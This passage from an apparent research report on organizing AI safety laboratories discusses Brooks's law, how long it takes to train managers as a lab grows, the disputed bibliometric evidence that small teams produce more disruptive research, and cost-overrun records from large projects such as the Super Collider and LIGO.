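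Brooks also counted the time spent training new people. In his example, three people have four months to do a job that should take 12 person-months, but they need two months to finish the first month's work. Nine person-months of work remain, so the manager adds two people to finish on time. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two work. That leaves seven person-months of work for five people to do in one month, so the project will be late anyway. Brooks concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

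Brooks's own numbers support a weaker conclusion than his law. Five people could finish the remaining seven person-months of work in 1.4 months, which is 4.4 months after the start, while the original three working alone would have finished after five months. The larger team would lose this advantage if it spent another three person-months dividing up the work again and doing extra testing. Brooks expected such extra work but did not estimate it, and he introduced the law as "oversimplifying outrageously". The law applies to projects that are already late, so it isn't a reason to start every project with a tiny team.

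The number of pairs also depends on how people divide the work. Eight teams of ten have 360 pairs inside the teams, and their eight leaders make another 28, for a total of 388 instead of 3,160. Brooks wrote that the number of independent subtasks sets the maximum number of workers. Translating hundreds of separate code libraries involves many such subtasks, while training a single frontier model involves fewer because a change to the data or the computing system can affect everyone.

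*When Agents Coordinate* (2026) provides a small test of Brooks's formula by measuring the messages that AI coding agents sent while working in teams. In teams of two, each agent sent the other about three messages. In teams of eight, each agent sent each teammate an average of 1.27 messages, for a total of about 71, compared with 168 at the two-agent rate. Most of the rapid growth came from an initial round of contact, and it stopped as teams grew larger. Human researchers may behave differently, but the result is a reason to treat the formula as an upper limit on the number of pairs that talk rather than as a forecast.

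People who use AI agents could still find coordination harder. In the model in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), each person's agents produce more work for colleagues to check and fit together as agents improve, so each added person requires more coordination. The paper suggests that five engineers with agents could match 50 without them. The smaller team would still have much less coordinating to do, because it has only 10 pairs of people instead of 1,225.

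### How long a laboratory would take to grow

A simple model shows what Penrose's argument could mean for a laboratory growing from 20 researchers to 320. If each manager has at most seven direct reports, 20 researchers need three managers and a director. For 320 researchers, the laboratory needs 46 managers, seven more to lead those managers, and a director. The total, including the director, rises from four managers to 54.

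Suppose each manager can train one new manager every 18 months, and new managers then do the same. The number of managers doubles every 18 months, so going from 4 to 54 takes log₂(54/4), or about 3.75 doublings, which is 5.6 years. After three years the laboratory has 16 managers, enough for about 91 researchers. At the AI engineers' salaries in The Great Refactor, 320 researchers would cost about $190 million a year, but the laboratory could use less than a third of that in its third year. If it hired all 320 at once, each of its first four managers would have 80 people to supervise.

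| Assumption changed | Managers at full size | Time to reach full size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 5.6 years |
| Training takes 9 months | 54 | 2.8 years |
| Half of new managers come from outside and need only 6 months | 54 | 3.8 years |
| Self-directed teams let each manager have 14 reports | 26 | 4.1 years |
| Four separate organizations of 80 researchers, each starting with 4 managers | 60 in total | 2.9 years |
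| 10% of managers leave each year | 54 | About 7 years |
| AI lets 32 researchers do the work of 320 | 6 | Under 1 year |

Training time matters most among the ordinary management choices, because halving it halves the whole delay. Halving the number of managers needed saves only about one doubling, or 18 months. Hiring experienced managers from outside helps to the extent that they learn the organization faster than a researcher learns to manage. Penrose's argument implies that they would still need some training from existing managers.

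Splitting the laboratory into four organizations saves nearly three years, mostly because growth starts with 16 managers instead of four. A single laboratory that began with 16 would take 2.6 years. The practical advantage of splitting is that 16 managers who have never met do not have to learn to run one organization together. Similarly, two studies that Tan and Mahoney review found that companies that franchised their outlets grew faster than companies that ran their own. The economist George Richardson, whose work Langlois discusses alongside Penrose's, pointed out that separate organizations can also coordinate through long-term contracts and other close relationships. Four safety laboratories could share computing or datasets without sharing managers, though they would have trouble training one very large model together.

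An FRO with 20 researchers mostly avoids the problem because it can start with the four managers it needs and close before it has to train many more. Some FRO founders have still struggled to manage even small teams that grow quickly. A laboratory that took 5.6 years to reach 320 researchers would have spent most of a typical FRO's lifetime growing to full size.

### Which limit comes first

Under these assumptions, if a donor offered $190 million a year, the shortage of managers would limit the laboratory's growth for more than five years. With $12 million a year, money would be the limit, because that pays for only about 20 researchers. If new managers needed just six months of training, the laboratory could have all 54 in under two years, and the supply of suitable researchers might become the limit instead.

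We can derive these consequences from theory, but not the training time, the number of experienced managers willing to move, or the amount by which AI raises each researcher's output. The last could matter most. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues suggest that AI may ease the shortage of managers by helping them solve problems and coordinate work, while *The Novelty Bottleneck* predicts that it will make management harder. The disagreement matters less for hiring than it seems to, because in either case a laboratory could do more with fewer people if each researcher became productive enough.

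The training time is easier to measure because existing laboratories have records of when they promoted researchers to management, how many of those people left, and which of their teams went on to do good work. A funder considering a laboratory of 320 people could ask for these records before committing to a growth plan.

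## Statistical studies of team size and disruptive research

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, *Nature*, 2019), the best-known study on this question, reported that small teams tend to start new lines of research, while large teams tend to develop existing ones. This is discouraging for a donor who hopes that several years of slow growth will produce a large laboratory that does better research than a small one. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans advised funders to act like venture capitalists and back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts".

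Other researchers have since shown that the result depends on how disruption is measured, and an October 2026 re-analysis reverses it. Taken at face value, the advice based on the original result counts against most of the large institutions proposed for AI safety.

### How the disruption index works

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith designed the disruption index, also called the CD index, for patents in 2017. They reasoned that when a discovery changes a field, later researchers cite it and stop citing the work it built on. When a discovery extends earlier work, they cite both. The index compares how often each happens:

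D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

- nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

D ranges from −1, when all later papers that cite the paper or its references cite both, to 1, when they all cite only the paper. If five later papers cite only the paper, two cite both, and three cite only its references, then D = (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3, so the paper is mildly disruptive.

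Wu and colleagues illustrate the scale with two physics papers that received similar numbers of citations. A 1987 paper that introduced a model of self-organized criticality scores 0.86, in the top 1%, because most later authors cite it alone. A 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted 70 years earlier, scores −0.58, in the bottom 3%, because people who cite it usually cite Bose and Einstein as well. Wolfgang Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize for this work, so a low-scoring paper can still be important.

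The index agrees with expert opinion to some extent. Wu and colleagues asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developing papers in their fields. The papers the scholars called disruptive had an average score in the top 2%, and those they called developing had one in the bottom 13%.

### Disruption falls as teams grow

Wu and colleagues collected more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They counted a paper's authors as its team and ranked products by disruption score. They could score far fewer products than they collected, especially in software.

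| Product | Collected | Scored | Fall in disruption rank from 1 to 50 team members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 42 million | 24.2 million | 70 percentiles |
| Patents | 5 million | 2.5 million | 30 percentiles |
| Software projects | 16 million | 26,900 | 50 percentiles |

The difference was also large among the most disruptive papers. Of papers with one author, 8.6% were in the top 5% for disruption, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. If team size made no difference, both figures would be 5%. However, papers with ten authors were 50% more likely than solo papers to be among the 5% most cited.

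Small teams also built on older and less popular work more often than large teams, which built on recent successes. Large teams were cited quickly, while small teams waited longer for recognition.

Wu and colleagues tested whether disruption falls with team size because different kinds of people work in large and small teams. They compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, using records for about 38 million scientists and controlling for year and broad field. Disruption still fell as teams grew. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), they estimated that about a third of the effect came from differences between scientists, and that nearly two thirds remained when they compared papers by the same scientist. They also found similar results in a sample of 45,553 papers when they used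 the wording of titles and abstracts to control for topic more finely.

### Longer reference lists lower the score

The most serious criticism concerns nₖ, the number of papers that cite a paper's references but not the paper itself. Suppose the paper in our example had also cited a popular textbook, and that 20 further papers cite the textbook but not the paper. D would fall from 3/10 (0.3) to 3/30 (0.1), although the research is the same. A longer reference list also makes it more likely that papers citing the original paper will also cite one of its references, which moves them from nᵢ to nⱼ.

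Reference lists have grown much longer. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) argues that this growth pushes disruption scores towards zero over time, regardless of any change in innovation. Because teams have grown over the same decades, a comparison that doesn't account for this effect would make large teams look less disruptive.

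One study tested how the number of references affects disruption scores, using 18,644 articles from the journal PNAS. Between 2011 and 2015, PNAS published some articles in a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus. These articles had similar team sizes and citation counts to the others but 39% more references. Their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference.

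Petersen and colleagues then examined team size in 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for the number of references and citations. Disruption differed between team sizes by only about 0.09 standard deviations, and its relationship with team size turned from negative to positive at eight or more authors.

They also object to ranking papers by percentile, because most scores are so close to zero that a tiny change can move a paper far up or down the ranking. Wu and colleagues report that review articles average −0.0009, at the 46th percentile, while the original papers they review average 0.0008, at the 77th. A difference of 0.0017 on a scale from −1 to 1 therefore becomes a difference of 31 percentiles, so a fall of 70 percentiles may be a small change in how researchers cite papers.

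### Do small teams need more time?

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted only citations from the first five years after publication. If small teams' discoveries take longer to catch on, five years is too short. Lin and colleagues ran the same kind of regression on papers from different years. Larger teams looked more disruptive after five years, but less disruptive after ten years or more. They got almost the same reversal when they followed 676,831 papers from 2005 for both five and twenty years.

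This answers the objection about the direction of the effect but not the one about its size. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle the disagreement by running all 320 combinations of the choices on which the two camps differed, along with several versions of the index, on 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005. About four fifths of the papers were in biology and medicine.

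| Estimated effect of larger teams on disruption | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Negative and statistically significant | 222 |
| Positive and statistically significant | 38 |
| Not statistically significant | 60 |

Comparing scientists with themselves made the estimates more negative, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that differences between people do not explain the result. Controlling for citations made them more positive. But all the estimates were very small. The model closest to Wu and colleagues' gave −0.024 standard deviations, and the one closest to Petersen's gave 0.006. After narrowing down the models, Leibel and Bornmann concluded that the negative effect was robust, but they doubted it had any practical importance.

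### The 2026 reversal

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, first reproduced the original pattern in a database of about 60 million publications. They then shuffled the citations so that the network contained no real information about disruption. About 85% of the fall in D with longer reference lists remained, so most of this fall has nothing to do with how original the papers are.

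Huang and Xie then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those in solo authors' papers. Larger teams now scored higher, whether they counted citations for two years, thirty years or any period in between. This is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' argument that the negative effect returns with time.

Deleting references is a crude test because it also changes which earlier papers count as a paper's sources. Larger teams also don't always cite more. In Huang and Xie's data for the 2000s, solo papers averaged 32.9 references, more than papers by teams of any size from two to nine. That average may include many solo papers with very short reference lists, which tend to get the highest disruption scores, but the explanation is still less straightforward than the main result suggests.

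Huang and Xie also propose a new index that applies the formula to one reference at a time and averages the results, so that citing more references does not automatically lower the score. On this index, disruption rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. The increase appears in all four broad fields they examined and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

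In a test on 1,469 papers that had won prizes or other recognition, the new index ranked a randomly chosen recognized paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the prize or list. The standard index did so 26% to 79% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

The new index may partly measure how often a paper is cited. If a paper has 1,000 citations, one of its references has 100, and 50 later papers cite both, the score for that reference is (950 − 50)/1,050, or 0.86. If the paper has only 20 citations and one later paper cites both, the score is (19 − 1)/119, or 0.15, even though in both cases 5% of the papers citing it also cite the reference. Prizewinning papers are usually highly cited, so they would tend to score well on any index that rises with citations. Papers by large teams also get more citations, which could explain some of their higher scores.

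Huang and Xie's work shows that the 2019 result is too fragile to guide the design of an institution. The sign of the effect of team size on disruption changes with reasonable choices of method, and the effect is close to zero in the studies that report its size in standard deviations. Huang and Xie do not claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive.

### Papers with missing references

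A separate dispute concerns database errors. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, no later paper can be counted as citing those references, so nⱼ and nₖ are both zero. Any later citation of the paper then gives it the maximum score of 1.

A 2023 study by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk concluded that science was becoming less disruptive. In its data, Vincent Holst and colleagues in Belgium found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a disruption score of 1, most of which had no recorded references. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Holst's team looked up 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references. The data are more likely to lack references for older papers, so the errors made past research look more disruptive. Vincent Ginis, who led the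 research, told his university, VUB, that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but that this does not show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

Park and his co-authors replied in *Nature* on the same day in August 2026. They said their critics' data, index and exclusions still showed a large decline, equal to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, they added that one in five works in the critics' data was non-research material such as editorials, obituaries and children's books.

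The argument about missing references is mainly about change over time, but the same errors could exaggerate the effect of team size, because older papers also have fewer authors. The errors do not seem to be the main cause of that effect. Leibel and Bornmann used only papers with complete reference data and still found a negative effect in most models. Huang and Xie left out papers with fewer than five references from their main analysis, and the standard index still fell as teams grew. Missing references therefore matter more to the claim that science is slowing down than to the choice between small and large teams.

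### Some jobs need many people

Even with a perfect disruption index, researchers could not show that large teams make research less disruptive, because the project often determines the size of the team. A physicist might work out a new theory alone and then join 50 colleagues to test an old one. Comparing her work on the two projects controls for her talent but not for the difference between the projects.

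To address this problem, Wu and colleagues separated theoretical from experimental papers by counting figures, assuming that experimental papers have more. Disruption fell as team size grew in both groups. But two experimental papers can still require very different numbers of people. The controls for topic have the same weakness, because a paper that proposes a new method and a paper that applies it to a thousand samples may use many of the same words.

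The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA had two authors and has a disruption score of 0.96, while the 2001 paper reporting the human genome sequence had more than 200 authors and scores −0.017, in the bottom 6%. Petersen and colleagues point out that the first cites 6 earlier works and the second 452, so the scores are hard to compare. Two people could not have sequenced the human genome in 2001, so a funder who wanted the sequence had to pay for a large team, even if the work did little to disrupt the field.

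### Hierarchy and distance

If size matters less than it seemed, how a team works together might matter more. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) measured the share of each paper's authors who had a leading role, which is 0.5 for a team of ten with five leaders. They started with papers whose authors' roles were known and estimated the share for another 16.4 million.

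Hierarchical teams produced less novel work than flat teams and more often developed existing ideas. Their papers got more citations at first but had less influence in the long run. Hierarchy made the people at the top more productive and those below them less productive. The same person was much more likely to produce disruptive work in a flat team than in a hierarchical team of the same size.

This evidence is somewhat stronger than the evidence on team size, because the results for novelty and long-run influence do not depend on the disruption index. But the type of work may again determine the team's structure. Routine measurements may need one leader and many assistants, while a new theory needs several people who can all contribute ideas.

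*Not Just Large* (2026) examined 150,817 papers that state what each author did and found that teams were becoming flatter in every country studied, although hierarchical teams still dominate in East Asia. It warns that sharing intellectual leadership may affect innovation differently from sharing management. A new laboratory short of managers could let many of its researchers choose and design projects while a few people handled budgets and hiring. Author lists cannot show whether this would let each manager supervise 14 people instead of seven, as in the growth model above.

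In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) studied the distance between collaborators on 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. Teams spread across different cities were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place, across all fields, periods and team sizes. Remote colleagues more often worked together on late-stage technical tasks and less often came up with ideas or designed research together.

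Petersen and colleagues object that Lin, Frey and Wu's study left out the number of references and citations, and that its regression controlled for time only by separating papers from before and after 2000. Remote work and reference lists both grew over the period studied. But the study looked only at whether D was above or below zero, which depends on nᵢ and nⱼ but not on nₖ. This avoids much of the problem with long reference lists, though missing references and self-citation can still affect the result. The finding is a modest reason to put the people who choose a laboratory's research direction in one building, and a weaker reason to turn down a good engineer who lives elsewhere.

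### Long-term funding for individual scientists

The terms of funding may matter too. Wu and colleagues examined 477,702 papers that acknowledged large government funders and found that small teams with this funding were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggested that reviewers might prefer safe proposals, that applicants might write to suit reviewers, or that scientists might feel bound to a plan once it was funded. The comparison relies on the same disruption index, so it is only suggestive.

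Better evidence comes from Pierre Azoulay, the MIT economist who warned about patronage in institutes with block funding. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biomedical research, with similarly accomplished scientists who had grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI funds people instead of projects, tolerates early failure and gives scientists great freedom to experiment. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and more specific goals, and are hard to renew if a project fails.

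Azoulay and colleagues estimated that HHMI support led scientists to publish 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations, after allowing for differences in the scientists' earlier records. HHMI scientists were more likely to move into new topics. They also published more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

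Matching scientists on their past records cannot control for everything HHMI's selectors noticed about a candidate's plans or ability. HHMI appointments also bring money and prestige, so freedom may not explain the whole difference. Nintil, a blog on science funding, calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and notes that HHMI supports a narrow elite. Azoulay has said it is unclear how far the model can scale. AI safety may have few researchers with the kind of record HHMI looks for.

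The finding still complicates setting 18-month milestones for an interpretability laboratory. Strict early milestones would make its funding more like an NIH grant, and researchers might choose safe projects to meet them. This matters less for translating code or collecting a dataset, where everyone can agree what progress looks like. For open-ended research, a funder could use an early review to check that the laboratory has hired good people and is learning from its experiments, without requiring a particular discovery. The funder would then have to accept some failed projects, and perhaps wait longer than the pace of AI development comfortably allows.

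### From papers to institutions

The team-size studies measure team size by the number of authors on a paper, not the number of employees in an organization. Teams of one to ten people wrote 98% of the papers that Wu and colleagues scored. An FRO with 20 staff would be larger than almost all of these teams if everyone signed each paper, and a laboratory with 320 researchers would be far outside the usual range. But a laboratory that size could publish hundreds of papers with four authors each, and the database would record only small teams.

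A large institute can therefore keep its research groups small, as HHMI's Janelia campus does, or give autonomy to separate divisions, as the new AI safety organization Resolution does. Evans's advice to fund disconnected efforts might still apply if the director of a large institute chose everyone's research direction, because small groups that all have to follow the same plan have little of the independence he recommended.

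Disruption is also the wrong goal for many of the proposed projects. If The Great Refactor succeeded, programmers would have safer versions of libraries they already use. A shared dataset should help researchers answer both new and existing questions, and they may keep citing the earlier work that defined the existing ones. Owen-Smith, who helped invent the index, told The Scientist that science needs large teams to strengthen existing ideas as well as small teams to take risks. New tools can still be disruptive. Wu and colleagues found that words such as "tool", "device" and "technique" were more common in the titles of disruptive papers, while "theory" and "model" were more common in the titles of papers that developed earlier work.

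Wu and colleagues' 2019 finding that smaller teams produce more disruptive papers is least reliable for computer science, the field closest to AI safety. Computer science and engineering were the only consistent exceptions, and the study's database covered journals, whereas computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. The stronger argument for small, independent groups in AI safety is that they need fewer managers and less coordination, which would be true even if their papers were no more disruptive.

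## Cost and schedule records of very large projects

Big projects usually cost more and take longer than planned, which is another consideration for a donor who still wants one large laboratory. The best-known evidence comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, an emeritus professor at Oxford. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, he has records of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. He and his co-author Dan Gardner told Next Big Idea Club that nearly 48% of big projects finish on budget, 8.5% finish on budget and on time, and 0.5% finish on budget, on time and with the promised benefits.

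Flyvbjerg used to give a much lower figure for the share of projects that stay within budget. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), he wrote that nine in ten megaprojects (projects of $1 billion or more) go over budget. The figures probably differ partly because about half of the projects in his cost data are IT projects, many of them small. The 0.5% figure is less certain than the 48%, because few projects have good records of their benefits.

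### Overruns by type of project

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared the actual and estimated costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types. They adjusted for inflation and used the estimate from the final decision to build, so the comparison excludes any earlier increases.

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over |
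|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

The average cost overrun is misleading for IT projects. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found that the median project cost exactly what its managers had estimated, while projects cost 1.8 times their estimates on average. A few extreme overruns account for the gap. One small software job with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000, which alone adds six percentage points to the average overrun across 4,677 projects.

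### Four explanations

Flyvbjerg gives most weight to optimism in explaining cost overruns. The head of a large infrastructure company once told him that a high-speed rail line had gone over budget because of delays, unexpected geology and rising prices. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) argue in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* that planners know about such problems from earlier projects and still allow too little for them.

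Promoters may also understate costs on purpose, because a project that looks cheap is easier to get approved. Executives in South Carolina pleaded guilty to fraud after misleading investors about the cost and completion date of two nuclear reactors. Planners who are optimistic but honest will use better data. Deception needs a different remedy because, as *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) points out, dishonest planners don't want an accurate forecast.

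Long projects are also exposed to more shocks, such as a change of government or a jump in prices. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, found that each extra year added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk of public IT projects. At that rate, a seven-year project would have about 17 points more cost risk than a three-year one, though longer projects are probably harder in other ways too.

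The last explanation is design. A solar farm repeats one panel thousands of times, so builders learn quickly and a fault in one panel stays there. Most nuclear plants are one-offs with many parts that depend on each other. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found an average overrun of 12% for four modular types (solar, wind, pipelines and electricity transmission) and 54% for everything else. The idea is plausible, but this comparison is a weak test of it, because they ranked all 23 types by overrun first and then classified the four with the lowest overruns as modular, which guaranteed that modular projects would do better. Pipelines also make up 437 of the 612 modular projects.

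By this reasoning, The Great Refactor has a fairly low risk of overruns because its libraries are separate, while a laboratory training a single frontier model would have a risk much closer to that of a nuclear plant.

### A forecast for a $200 million laboratory

Flyvbjerg's main remedy is reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, measures how far each missed its estimate, and adjusts the new estimate to match. This avoids relying on the planners' own view of how their project will go.

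Planners often object that nothing like their project exists. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate how unique their project was from 1 to 10, and each extra point was associated with an overrun about five percentage points higher. The paper also describes a Swedish official who had to estimate the cost of decommissioning nuclear plants in 2004 without any data on decommissioning. He used Flyvbjerg's figures for roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum. Later data put the average overrun for decommissioning at 34%, higher than for roads and bridges but slightly lower than for tunnels and rail, so the figures he borrowed were a good guide.

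A safety laboratory with a budget of $200 million over five years could employ about 67 researchers at The Great Refactor's rates for AI engineers, if it spent nothing on computing. IT projects are a reasonable reference class for such a laboratory because their main costs are also skilled staff and computers, their parts depend on one another, and there are thousands of cases. Large research programmes such as the $3 billion Human Genome Project are too few to form their own class.

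| Final cost | Chance, if the laboratory is like an IT project |
|---|---|
| More than $300 million | 18% |
| More than $400 million | 11% |
| More than $600 million | 6% |
| More than $1 billion | 3% |

The 18% comes from the 2026 data. The 11% is the share of projects in the 2022 study that more than doubled in cost (495 of 4,677). The other two rows use that study's fitted curve. On that curve, among projects that more than double in cost, the fraction that cost over x times their budget is (x/2)^−1.3. The median outcome is $200 million, but the average is $346 million. A funder who wanted about an 80% chance of having enough money would keep another $100 million in reserve.

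The choice of reference class is easy to dispute. The average IT project in the 2022 study had an estimated cost of $6.6 million, and its managers usually knew what they were supposed to deliver. Aerospace projects may be closer to the laboratory in size and novelty, and using them instead would raise the estimated chance of passing $300 million from 18% to 42%. Fusion researchers have the same difficulty, and *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) accepts that risk patterns may not carry over from other fields but calls borrowing them "the only pragmatic route" for now. The forecast is most useful for prompting questions about what the reserve is and who would pay if it ran out.

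### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that the US government began building near Waxahachie, Texas, with a planned circumference of 87 kilometres. In 1987, its supporters told Congress that it would cost $4.4 billion. The official estimate was about $8 billion by 1991, and by 1993 some estimates were above $11 billion. Congress cancelled the project that October, after about $2 billion had been spent and crews had dug roughly a quarter of the tunnel.

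Inflation explains some of the increase, but a redesign in 1990 added roughly $2 billion. Physicists had become worried that the beam would be unstable, so they widened the opening in the magnets and doubled the energy at which protons entered the main ring. The ring needed thousands of nearly identical magnets, which multiplied the cost of a design that the physicists had not finished testing, even though repetition is supposed to make a project safer.

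The managers also disagreed about how to run the project. The laboratory's director, Roy Schwitters, was a physicist, while Joe Cipriano, the Department of Energy's project director from May 1990, came from the Pentagon. The department wanted the formal cost controls used in defence contracts, which many physicists resented as bureaucracy. In 1993, government auditors complained that the laboratory still lacked a fully working system for tracking costs and schedules. Meanwhile, the Cold War had ended, Congress was trying to cut the deficit, and most of the money expected from other countries had not arrived.

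Optimism about the magnets and long exposure to politics both fit this history well. It is harder to know whether anyone deliberately understated the original $4.4 billion estimate.

### How Barry Barish rescued LIGO

LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, had equally serious management problems and survived. The physicists Kip Thorne, Rainer Weiss and Ronald Drever led it jointly at first. *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves* (2016) attributes many delays in 1984 and 1985 to arguments between Drever and Weiss. NSF pressed for a single director, and Rochus Vogt took over in 1987. Vogt helped win the money from Congress but had trouble leading the project as it grew, according to the summary of Caltech's *Thomas A. Tombrello Oral History Interview on LIGO*. By 1994, NSF was withholding hundreds of millions of dollars because of poor management, according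 to The Forward's *Barry Barish* (2017).

Barish, a particle physicist, replaced Vogt that year. In CERN Courier's *Success in scientific management* (2020), he said he first made the team smaller by moving out people he thought would not contribute constructively. He then looked for the skills LIGO lacked. It had plenty of physicists, but he thought its planned gas laser was the wrong choice, so he switched to solid-state lasers and brought in experts from Hannover, Adelaide and Stanford to work on them. He also recruited engineers and project managers.

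Barish used enough formal management to keep work on LIGO on time but left researchers free to change the design. He argued that LIGO needed this freedom, unlike a construction project, because physicists keep finding better ways to make an instrument, while a bridge stays the same once it is built. He planned to build a first version to test the concept and then improve it. He also separated the laboratory that ran the detectors from a wider collaboration that any committed scientist could join.

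The new management quickly helped with funding. In November 1994, NSF's governing board approved a revised plan and cost estimate. Matters of Gravity, a newsletter for gravity researchers, named stronger management as one of the main reasons for the approval.

Much of this is Barish's own account of his success, and LIGO also had an unusually patient funder. LIGO made its first detection in 2015, more than 20 years after he arrived. Still, the change in NSF's attitude within months is good evidence that new managers can save a failing research project. Barish and his project manager, Gary Sanders, had worked together on a detector for the Super Collider, and the collider's cancellation left them free to join LIGO. AI safety has few large projects from which a struggling laboratory could recruit such managers.

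### Are the overruns partly a statistical effect?

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues think their data make projects look better than they are, because badly run organizations keep poor records or refuse to share them. Only 29 of the 367 firms they contacted for the IT study agreed to take part, and the study left out cancelled projects. The data could also make public works look worse than they are, since auditors and academics are more likely to study a project with a scandalous overrun.

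*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that overruns can appear even when nobody is optimistic or dishonest. Suppose ten projects would each cost $100 million, and planners estimate five at $80 million and five at $120 million, so the estimates are right on average. A funder who picks the five with the lowest estimates will see every one go 25% over budget. This is the winner's curse, and it gets worse as more proposals compete for the same money. AI safety donors choosing among many proposals should expect it even from honest applicants. Raising every estimate by the same percentage would make the total budget more realistic but would not change which proposals look best.

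The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured from. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) followed Swedish transport projects from early planning to completion and found that costs rose by only about 7% on average after the final go-ahead. Most of the growth came earlier, while planners were still working out the design. Eliasson blames the government for almost never dropping a project once it is in the national plan. He also cites evidence that outside reviews of cost estimates greatly reduced overruns in Norway, and that reference-class forecasting reduced them in Britain.

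Other critics reject Flyvbjerg's emphasis on delusion and deception. *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) questions his methods and conclusions. *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier, 2018) replies by criticizing inconsistent baselines and the removal of outliers. The dispute is mostly about what causes overruns. A funder still needs a reserve even if selection explains much of the average overrun.

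### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought underestimating difficulty could be useful. He studied 11 development projects in the 1960s and argued that a "hiding hand" conceals obstacles from planners, who would otherwise never start. He thought that once committed, they find solutions they could not have predicted. Denmark's Great Belt bridge fits this pattern, since it cost 45% more than planned but had 90% more benefits.

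Flyvbjerg and Bester found that extra benefits made up for extra costs in only 20% of public investments, and that these projects did not gain enough to offset the losses on the rest. In *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, Ika (2018) replies that this test misrepresents Hirschman's idea of the hiding hand. Ika finds that the hiding hand was more common than its opposite in 161 World Bank projects.

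Hirschman's argument is stronger for research than for roads, because one discovery can be worth more than many failed projects cost, while a road cannot carry a thousand times its expected traffic. Flyvbjerg and Bester also usually measure benefits in the first year of operation, and LIGO detected nothing in its first year. But funders cannot tell in advance which underestimated projects will succeed as LIGO did, so the argument supports tolerating some overruns but not accepting low estimates.

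### When the main costs are staff and computing

A research laboratory with a fixed budget may never show an overrun, because it can do less work instead. *Next Generation Observatories* (2021) explains that NSF gives its large facilities no extra money after the first construction award, so a project heading over budget has to reduce its scope. If the $200 million laboratory's plan needed the average $346 million, it would finish about 58% of the work. Its accounts would show no overrun, so a funder would have to compare results with the original plan to notice the shortfall.

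A laboratory is also easier to stop. If it closes halfway, it can publish its results and its researchers can use what they have learned elsewhere, whereas a quarter of a tunnel is useless to physicists. A laboratory's funder can therefore release money in stages and avoid the commitment that Eliasson blames for Swedish overruns. Long leases and multi-year computing contracts would reduce this advantage.

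Computing comes in identical units, so the price of a given amount may be as predictable as the cost of a solar farm. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that data centres may be modular but have no figures for them. The amount of computing researchers will need is much harder to predict, since they may have to rerun failed experiments.

Delay is probably a bigger danger to AI safety projects than cost overruns. LIGO could wait two decades because gravitational waves would still be there. An AI safety laboratory that finished on budget but two years late might have spent its $200 million studying models that nobody used any more.

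## Two histories: the Human Genome Project and the Human Brain Project

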